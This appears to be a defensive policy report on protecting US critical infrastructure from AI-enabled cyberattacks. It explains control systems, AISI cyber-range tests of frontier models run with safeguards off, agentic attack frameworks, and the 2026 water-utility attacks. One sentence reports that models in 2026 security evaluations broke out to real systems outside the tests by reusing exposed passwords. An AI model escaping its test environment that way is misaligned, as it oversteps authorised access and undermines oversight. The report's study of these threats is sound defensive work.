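# Hardening Critical Infrastructure Against AI-Enabled Cyberattacks: Defensive Measures and Policy Levers

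## Critical infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as water, power and hospitals. Computers control much of the physical equipment in these systems, so someone who breaks into the computers may be able to stop or damage the equipment. Hardening a system means making it harder to break into and limiting the damage when someone does.

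An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which an AI model does part of the work, from writing code to carrying out steps by itself. Jiwon Lim of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* that AI would soon let attackers run operations that used to take far more resources and expertise. The equipment they target is often much older than the AI, and much of the difficulty in defending it comes from its age.

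### The sectors and who answers for them

Congress wrote the US definition of critical infrastructure into law shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Deciding what qualifies has proved difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a policy history for members of Congress, describes how a federal database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it listed petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants. A later, much stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises operators on security, and others told auditors that this list was of little use.

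For most purposes the government instead works with 16 sectors, each of which has at least one lead agency, called a "sector risk management agency".

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
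| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy (electricity, oil and natural gas) |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

CISA, which Congress created in 2018, coordinates across all the critical infrastructure sectors. The lead agencies' legal duties include assessing their sector's risks and preparing for emergencies, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Lead agencies work largely through voluntary partnerships and are not necessarily regulators. Infrastructure owners keep the final responsibility for the risk to their own assets.

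According to CSIS, private firms own an estimated 50 to 85 percent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector. These firms range from large corporations to small businesses. In this report, an operator is any organization that runs critical infrastructure, whether a utility, hospital, company or town. A vendor is a company that makes and supports the software or equipment an operator uses.

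One operator's problems can easily spread to others. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and automakers temporarily stopped production. The utility bore only part of the loss. The fire was an accident, but an operator deciding how much to spend on security would likewise bear only part of the loss from an attack.

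The federal side of this arrangement has been changing. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the council through which agencies and operators could discuss weaknesses in confidence. More than a year later it moved to replace the council with a body called ANCHOR-CI, according to the trade news site CyberScoop. CISA had lost about 1,000 employees by July 2025, according to Representative Eric Swalwell in *Fully Operational* (2026), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that month. In October 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was rebuilding after the cuts and had given itself a year to review its services.

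### One pump, from sensor to office

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the machinery in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A single pump that lifts treated water into a storage tank illustrates most of it. A sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. The PLC holds a program and a target value, the set point. It switches the pump's motor on when the level drops below the set point and off when the tank is full enough. The sensor, controller and motor form a control loop. Such loops run continuously, with cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes, and normally need no human intervention.

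Staff watch the loop on a control-room screen called the human-machine interface, which shows the tank level and the state of the pump and lets them change the set point. If the tank is some miles away, the plant also needs a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Its server in the control room uses radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to collect readings from each distant PLC at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and to send back new set points.

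Engineers write and change the PLC's control logic on a separate machine, the engineering workstation, and load it into the PLC from there. The workstation is more useful to an intruder than the screen, because the intruder can use it to replace the control logic and not just make the adjustments that the screen's designers allowed.

Many plants also have connections to the outside. Remote access lets an on-call employee or a vendor's technician diagnose a fault without driving to the site. A link to the office network gives managers production figures, but it also makes the control system reachable from the computers that handle email and billing.

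Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, from sensors to engineering workstations. Office systems are information technology (IT). The distinction depends more on function than on hardware, since a control-room screen may well run on an ordinary desktop computer. OT used to run on specialised equipment with no outside connection, which engineers call an air gap. According to CSIS, operators gave up many of these gaps to gain efficiency and remote management.

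Some sites, typically chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, add a safety instrumented system. Its sensors and controllers bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Older designs keep this system entirely separate from the control system. Some newer designs connect the two, which is convenient for staff but may give an intruder a route between them.

An attacker who controls the right point in this chain can switch the pump off. They can also change alarm thresholds or put false readings on the screen, both of which NIST lists as incidents. Staff who trust a false reading may cause harm themselves by trying to correct a problem that does not exist.

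### Why OT is harder to protect than IT

Office security relies on machines that are replaced every three to five years, updates that often install themselves, and reboots that take a few minutes. Little of this is true of OT. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, so a PLC from 2012 can still be in ordinary service. Many OT systems also run on operating systems that vendors no longer patch.

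Much of this equipment also lacks protections that are standard on office computers. Many systems may have no encryption, error logging or passwords, and too little memory or computing power to add them. Communication protocols often lack protections too. The original form of Modbus, a common protocol, does not check who sent a command, so a PLC that uses it will act on a correctly formed command from any machine that can reach it. An intruder on such a network can therefore operate a pump without exploiting a software flaw, and fixing flaws will not prevent this.

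IT and OT also have different priorities. IT departments put the confidentiality and integrity of data first. In OT, human safety comes first and keeping the process running comes second, and NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety. Locking a screen after several wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts office, but in a control room it could prevent staff from stopping a pump during an emergency.

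Many processes run continuously, and operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to change a system. The vendor and the operator both need to test an update thoroughly before installing it, because a faulty one can itself interrupt the process. In some cases only one vendor can service the system, and it may withdraw support if the operator installs another company's software without approval. Some equipment is at remote sites that are hard to reach. These constraints are typical, but the difference from office computers is probably smaller for control-room screens and workstations, which resemble them, than for PLCs.

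### Flaws, fixes and the public lists

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a vendor's change to software or firmware that removes the vulnerability. Operators can fix some vulnerabilities without a patch, for example by changing a factory password.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly reported flaws standard numbers, so that vendors and operators know they are discussing the same flaw. CISA funds the programme, and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, runs it under contract. In April 2025 the funding was reportedly about to end, but support from industry and government partners led to its renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

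The catalogue is far too long for any operator to treat every entry as urgent. CISA therefore keeps a shorter list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which attackers have already used. It can also order civilian federal agencies, though not private operators, to fix particular flaws. In June, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a new directive would change how those agencies rank their risks.

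### How an intrusion unfolds

Most intrusions follow a similar path. The attacker first finds a target, either by searching the internet for exposed equipment or by choosing an organisation and studying it. The attacker often gets in through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a vulnerable device that faces the internet. The first account or machine compromised usually has limited access rights, so the attacker then tries to gain wider ones, ideally an administrator's. With those rights, the attacker moves through the network, from the office network towards the control system if that is the goal. The final step may be theft, a ransom demand for locked files, or a change to the way a pump runs.

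Attackers can sometimes skip most of this. If a PLC is connected directly to the internet with no password, they have to do little more than find it.

Small utilities are targets too. *Agencies, critical infrastructure balance evolving cybersecurity risks* (2026), a Federal News Network interview with Dave Hinchman of GAO, covers hacks on water systems, among other topics. CSIS reports that Volt Typhoon, a group with links to China, had access for nearly a year to the OT network of the Littleton Electric Light & Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. The group wanted information that would help in planning a later attack on physical equipment, such as the utility's operating procedures and the layout of the grid, and was not trying to cause an immediate blackout. Such groups favour legitimate tools already on the victim's machines, which leaves defenders little foreign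 software to find.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, targeted industrial control systems and reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on Stuxnet's fifteenth anniversary, concluded from the attack that cybersecurity was no longer a matter for IT alone.

### Where a defence can act

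Some defences keep intruders out. These include patches and requiring a second proof of identity, besides the password, from anyone who connects from outside. Other defences try to limit how far an intruder can get. The main one is segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach another. NIST recommends that no traffic pass directly between the office and control networks, and that staff use separate accounts on each. Monitoring also helps if it catches the intruder before they reach the control system.

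The remaining measures help an operator survive damage. For the pump, that means a spare controller, a safe copy of the PLC's program and people who know how to run the pump by hand. NIST advises operators to design systems that can step down gradually from full automation to an emergency mode in which staff do more, and then to manual operation.

US policy has shifted along this range over time. After 2001 it focused on identifying and protecting vital assets. In 2006 a federal advisory task force called that approach "brittle", arguing that nobody could protect every target and that adversaries could find ways to defeat the defences. A 2013 presidential directive gave more weight to resilience, which means keeping a service running when parts of it fail. The Congressional Research Service reads the 2024 memorandum that replaced it, NSM-22, as a partial return to protecting particular assets.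 The Trump administration has since put NSM-22 under review.

The Littleton intrusion shows why an operator cannot rely on resilience alone. The intruders stole plans of the grid, which spare controllers and manual pumps could not have prevented. Only keeping the intruders out, or away from the control network, would have helped. But once an attacker has wrecked a motor, a firewall cannot undo the damage, and the plant needs another motor and someone who can start it.

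## What AI changes for an attacker

An attacker can ask an AI model for help, such as writing a script or explaining an error message, or can let it work as an agent. An agent runs a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until it reaches its goal or fails. In autumn 2026, many attackers began using free software that equips agents with hacking tools to automate stages of an intrusion. Security agencies call these packages agentic offensive frameworks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they were first meant for red teaming, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission.

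According to CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 30, 2026), agentic offensive frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. How much the frameworks help depends on the step of the attack.

### From finding a target to stopping a pump

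Finding exposed equipment was already easy before AI. Some services scan the internet and let people search the results, so an attacker looking for a certain type of PLC could get a list of addresses. It took longer to work out what each device was and which known flaws applied to it. AI agents can do this for many targets at once. But a controller with no connection to the outside won't appear in the search results, whichever model the attacker uses.

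The next step is getting in. Attackers have used models to write deceptive emails for years, as Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) mentions. Developing exploits for industrial equipment used to require someone who understood the device. More recently, AI has sharply cut the expertise and time needed, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies.

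Faster exploit writing can lengthen the exposure window, the time between an exploit becoming available and the operator removing or blocking the vulnerability. If AI produces a working exploit sooner, the window opens sooner, but a plant that has to wait weeks for a planned outage cannot close it any earlier. AI helps an attacker much less where a device still has its factory password, since an ordinary script can already try that password on thousands of devices.

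Once inside, the attacker has to gain wider access rights and move through the network. This probably used to demand the most skill, because networks differ and a ready-made script rarely fits. AI agents now do some of it unaided. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes attacks, observed by Italy's national cybersecurity agency, in which agents used one breached machine to reach systems with no direct internet connection. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours and sometimes wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past security tools. An agent still cannot cross from the office network to the control network if segmentation blocks all traffic in that direction, but it can quickly test many routes for a mistake in the settings.

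The last step of an attack differs most between an office and a plant. Stealing files or locking them for ransom takes little knowledge of the victim's business. To do deliberate damage through a PLC, an attacker needs to know what each value in its memory controls and what the staff will do when an alarm sounds. The Volt Typhoon group sought this kind of knowledge when it looked for operating procedures at the Littleton utility. A model may be able to explain a manual or a common type of control program, which would lower the barrier somewhat, but the attacker would still need to obtain information about how the particular plant is wired.

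### Test results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest public series of measurements. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the figure was 50 percent, and one model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

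AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

Single tasks show little about whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 14 hours. The best of seven models released before March 2026 completed about half the steps, according to the unsigned wiki page *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview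 became the first model to complete all of them, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, not an energy plant as its name suggests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and automated software monitors the machines for malicious activity. AISI did not deliberately build in a route through these defences.

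AISI gave each model a connection to the network but no account on it, and asked it to gain administrator control of the research section without hints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one never did. The run counts below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and the times and costs from Zorz.

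| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a technical fault stopped a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour suggests that the best models can do more than run through a list of known weaknesses.

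Several features made the test easier than a real attack. No security staff watched for the intrusion or responded to it. AISI had switched off one Windows protection for stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach protected internal services, but a mistake in a router's settings let them skip that step.

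Other features probably made the test harder, because the range had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten accounts and outdated machines that build up in real organisations. AISI also noted that a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It is hard to say how these differences balance out, but the missing defenders seem the most serious gap, since a security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. However, many small operators have nobody watching their networks overnight, so the test may be closer to reality for them.

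The larger limitation for a water plant is that Zero Energy contains no pumps or PLCs. AISI has also tested models in a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the wiki page describes as more complex than the company network. A model that succeeds on Zero Energy may be able to take over a well-defended office network, which is often the way into a plant, but this doesn't show that it could then operate the equipment, whether safely or destructively.

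AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so ordinary OpenAI customers would not get the same results. Attackers can avoid such safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, attackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. But AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

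### Intrusions in which agents did much of the work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the first detailed accounts of intrusions carried out with AI in 2025. In August it described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of the decisions. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its output.

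At the start of July 2026, eight AI agents spent four days breaking into a Taiwanese government network, where they stole data and compromised accounts. The Israeli security company Dream documented the case and suspected a group linked to China. Security Arsenal, summarising Financial Times reporting, said the agents had very little human supervision. The public account rests largely on one company's investigation, and outsiders can't easily check who was responsible or how autonomous the agents were.

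By November such attacks had become common enough for several governments to issue warnings. The ARTEX framework drew the most attention. On November 13 the FBI circulated a notice about it, which Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* summarised. An attacker can direct ARTEX in ordinary language, without knowing the underlying commands.

CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks, with victims including federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It gave no total, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert therefore does not show what share of intrusions now involve agents, or how many of the victims were utilities or hospitals.

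Otto writes that Switzerland's cyber agency confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, and that the victims included critical infrastructure operators. In the Italian cases, one agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while five others gathered information, mapped targets, looked for vulnerabilities, broke in and kept access. Canada's government found agents targeting its own systems and warned that it might take some public web services offline while it installed patches. Otto also links the frameworks to recent breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the nonprofit College Board. The agents' share of the work probably varied a great deal between these cases.

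The Italian agency concluded that the frameworks give inexperienced attackers a reach they rarely had before. They do not yet seem to remove the need for skill entirely. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn the tools. Gray is watching for pay-per-use services that would run the frameworks for customers. Ransomware spread in a similar way, when its developers began renting it to people who could not have written it.

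### The campaign against Siemens controllers

Most of these intrusions were into office systems. The clearest official account of attackers using AI against industrial equipment is the joint advisory on Siemens controllers that NSA (2026) announced on August 19. The NSA issued it with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.

The attackers were targeting five families of Siemens PLCs in the United States: the S7-200, S7-300, S7-400, S7-1200 and S7-1500, which includes safety controllers. The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies added that defence manufacturers use the same equipment and could become targets, and that attackers were also targeting other makes of PLC.

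According to the NSA, the attackers first used internet scanning services to look for internet-exposed controllers that ran outdated software or had weak protection. They then had AI use public information about the controllers and their known vulnerabilities to write scripts for getting into them, collecting passwords and disrupting service, among other aims. Some controllers had default or minimal password settings, which made access easier.

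The scripts used a freely available programming library for industrial automation, and the attackers disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools. Engineers use similar software to read values from their own equipment, so security staff could easily mistake an intruder's script for a colleague's. Once connected, the scripts could read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control program. For the pump in the first section, an attacker could read and change both the set point and the logic that controls when the motor runs.

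The agencies judged that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" and preparation for later disruption. The attackers could improve their scripts by trying them on particular PLC models. They could also read the controllers' data to learn how a plant worked and which values to change later. The attackers also wrote to some of the controllers' memory, which the agencies thought might have been a test or preparation for a later attack.

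The advisory names no group or country and does not say how many sites were affected. It lists injuries and damaged equipment as possible consequences but reports no case of either. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes reconnaissance and testing but no confirmed destructive attacks.

The agencies also do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Since the library was already public, a competent programmer could probably have written something similar. The agencies were concerned that attackers no longer need a competent programmer and can revise their scripts quickly when defences change. Their first recommendations, such as taking controllers off the internet, would work equally well against human-written scripts. Some operators may not know that this advice applies to them,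 because an outside contractor set up their remote connection.

### How much AI adds

Sceptics argue that attackers have little need for AI while so much equipment is easy to break into. In June 2026 US agencies warned of attacks on automatic tank gauges, which measure the contents of storage tanks. These attacks did not require AI. The attackers were exploiting weak passwords and SQL injection, a decades-old type of web flaw, according to TechRadar's *NSA warns that cybercriminals are targeting this one critical component*.

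AI models themselves often rely on the same openings. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The NCSC, which has itself warned strongly about AI, wrote in November that the frameworks exploit only known weaknesses and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Arete similarly found that, in a campaign against FortiGate network devices, AI made the attacker more efficient at scale but did not replace technical skill.

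The number of attacks now supports the sceptics less than it did in September. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin reported that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Part of that rise may come from attackers switching to AI tools, so it does not by itself prove that the total number of attacks has grown.

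The main reply to the sceptics is that the weaknesses are old, but AI makes them cheaper to attack. Many have stayed open for years without causing harm, partly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets than a small town's water plant. At the median cost in AISI's test, a hundred attempts would total less than $17,000. The figure is only illustrative, because it comes from a simulation and covers only model use, but it is far below what a hundred attempts by a skilled team would cost. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, said in a press release that cheap autonomous attacks could bring "an avalanche of new cyberattacks".

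This reply seems right for equipment that is exposed to the internet. An operator that was safe mainly because nobody had bothered to attack it should expect to lose that protection. The argument is weaker for a plant that has properly separated its control network, because more attempts do not create a connection where none exists.

The Zero Energy result is a separate problem for the sceptics, whose evidence covers what attackers have done so far, often with cheap open models. AISI's evidence shows what stronger models can do when a network has no easy way in. In an assessment of AI's effect up to 2027, NCSC had expected AI to improve existing methods, not create new ones. After the Zero Energy test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Fixing old weaknesses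 is still the most useful thing most operators can do, but it may not be enough once attackers have models that strong.

In November the NCSC also forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). If the forecast refers to intrusions, it looks cautious, because by the end of that month Switzerland and the United States had reported AI agents breaking into infrastructure organisations. An AI-run attack that stops a pump or cuts off power would go further. Neither CISA's alert nor the Siemens advisory describes such an attack, although the agencies believed that the people probing the Siemens controllers were preparing to cause disruption.

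## Which sectors are most exposed

When AI makes attacks take less effort, operators that attackers can already reach easily are most at risk. A sector's exposure depends on how reachable its systems are, how weak its defences are, how much attackers want to get in, and how much harm an outage causes and how quickly.

### Comparing the sectors

How easily attackers can reach a sector depends largely on how many of its control systems face the internet. Many of the water-system PLCs that attackers hit in July 2026 were connected to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). The electricity grid is also becoming easier to reach. CSIS cites a 2024 warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that helps write the grid's security standards, that the number of susceptible points on the grid was growing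 by about 60 a day.

Defences tend to be weakest where operators are small and no rule requires stronger security. According to CSIS, security remains voluntary for manufacturers outside the defence supply chain and for telecommunications companies. The grid's binding standards cover the bulk power system but not the local networks that deliver electricity to homes.

How much attackers want to get into a sector depends on who they are. Criminals look for victims who will pay, and CSIS lists health care, financial services and IT among the main targets of extortion. States may want disruption, publicity or information. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and partner agencies, 2026) describes a group that has disrupted these controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. *The Cyberattacks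 on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (CSIS) adds a county government in Indiana, fuel tanks at petrol stations and the Los Angeles metro to the list of Iran's targets.

The harm from an outage depends partly on how much of the supply is stored. A town may have several hours of water in its tower, but the grid stores little electricity, so a power cut takes effect at once and can soon stop water pumps and phone networks too. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, recalls the Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid, which began in 2015 and left residents without power.

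| Sector | Exposure | Main reasons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | High | Controllers open to the internet, many very small utilities, repeated attacks by state-linked groups | Paganini; FBI, CISA and partner agencies |
| Local government | High | State-linked groups attack it alongside water, and many towns run their own water systems | FBI, CISA and partner agencies; McLaughlin |
| Health care | High | A main target of extortion, and an outage can delay urgent treatment | CSIS on extortion |
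| Electricity | Medium for the bulk grid, high for small local utilities | Binding standards stop short of local distribution, and an outage does harm at once | CSIS |
| Manufacturing | Medium | Mostly voluntary security and exposed PLCs, but many outages mainly cost money | CSIS; NSA |
| Telecommunications | Medium | Voluntary security, and other sectors depend on its networks | CSIS |
| Finance | Lower | A main target of extortion, but large banks have security teams and an outage rarely endangers life | CSIS on extortion |

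The ratings are judgements, and those for telecommunications and finance are the least certain. Water ranks above the bulk grid because attackers keep getting into water systems with little effort, even though a regional blackout would be worse than most water outages. Health care would rank high even if only criminals targeted it, but states have also attacked companies that supply it. McLaughlin mentions that hackers with ties to Iran broke into the medical technology company Stryker in spring 2026 and destroyed data.

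A single rating for manufacturing hides a good deal of variation. A factory that makes ordinary consumer goods can often stop for a week without endangering anyone outside it, but stopping one that makes medicines or treatment chemicals may put the public at risk.

### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

War between the United States and Iran began on February 28, 2026. In April, federal agencies warned that an Iranian-affiliated group was breaking into PLCs exposed to the internet. They updated the warning on July 22 to add that the intruders had disabled shutdown and alarm functions in some control programs, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting staff.

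Four days later, attackers began a coordinated attack that targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27. That Monday morning, an operator in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a local tank. McLaughlin reports that workers took a couple of hours to restore the flow by running the pump manually. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credited the water tower in its headline.

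Most effects elsewhere in Minnesota were milder. In Plymouth, attackers took offline several controllers that track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms, but the water supply continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. No city in the state issued a boil-water advisory, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*.

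The most damaging attack took place in Clayton County, Georgia, outside Atlanta. The attackers locked operators out and shut down a pump station, and water pressure fell. The county water authority, which serves about 300,000 people, issued a boil-water advisory and restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran’s Water Signal*. Utilities in Michigan and New Jersey also had outages.

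FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of July 30, explains how a simple attack could have these effects. The attackers reached Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 PLCs over the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. The utility's computers could then no longer find or log in to the controllers, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

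The damage depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Losing a PLC that runs a pump may cut off water to a neighbourhood, whereas losing one that reports a tank level is only a nuisance. Some utilities reported flooding to the FBI, and others reported a loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell customers to boil their water after a pump fails.

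At least one organisation also found changes to its control programs at several sites. This is more worrying than a changed password because a pump with an altered program may appear to work normally, while staff notice a changed password as soon as they can't log in. In the Iranian-affiliated campaign that agencies described on July 22, intruders at one site left the normal functions in place but overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits.

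Contractors may help explain how the attackers hit so many utilities at once. The FBI and EPA found that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attack that works on one customer may work on the next. CISA warned the same day that even well-run utilities might have undocumented cellular modems installed by an employee, vendor or contractor. In August, the water-sector supplier Micro-Comm disclosed a data breach and advised its customers to change their passwords. The FBI told the company that the attack was opportunistic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*.

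### How many utilities and states

The published counts differ because they measure different things and come from different dates, while reports were still coming in. On July 30 the FBI and EPA said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. By August 4 the figure was at least 12 states, according to unnamed sources in ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

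A later count, Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), is lower. It combined press reports with analysis by CSIS experts. The state totals in its table, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. A count based largely on press reports will miss any attack that a utility or state kept quiet, which probably explains the three missing states.

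CISA gave the first federal total in guidance dated August 21, which reported malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector in July (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). Some headlines, including SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, reported this as more than 100 utilities. But a single utility can have several exposed systems, as Plymouth did, and CISA's figure covers all of July. CSIS's commentary on the Iran question also gives a figure of 100 municipalities but doesn't cite a source.

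The best evidence indicates that the attacks reached water utilities in at least 12 states and that about 55 attacks became public. The attacks could have affected close to 100 utilities, but CISA's count does not establish that.

The concentration in Minnesota is hard to explain. Small Wars Journal suspects that the attackers chose the state for its prominence in US election politics. Another possible explanation is that one contractor's standard set-up was common there. Minnesota also started a statewide response within two days, so it may have found more of its victims than other states did.

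### The suspected Iranian link

*US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (Volz and Londoño, 2026) reports US officials' preliminary view that Iran was probably responsible. By mid-August, the US government had not formally blamed anyone. The officials warned that their view could change and that other hackers might be posing as Iranians to raise tensions, though former intelligence officials thought such impersonation unlikely.

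Much of the case rests on similarities to an earlier campaign. CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 industrial devices in a campaign that began in November 2023. At the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the group made equipment display anti-Israel messages. The 2026 attackers also looked for poorly protected programmable logic controllers (PLCs) on the internet, and they struck during a war.

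The July attacks only partly resemble the earlier intrusions. The July 22 warning listed several types of controller, but not the two MicroLogix series that the FBI and EPA named eight days later. The earlier intruders had also mostly rewritten control programs, while the July attackers mostly locked people out. The public technical evidence pointing to Iran is therefore fairly weak so far, although these differences don't rule Iran out, since a group that attacks whatever it finds would probably move from one model to another. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran without presenting direct evidence.

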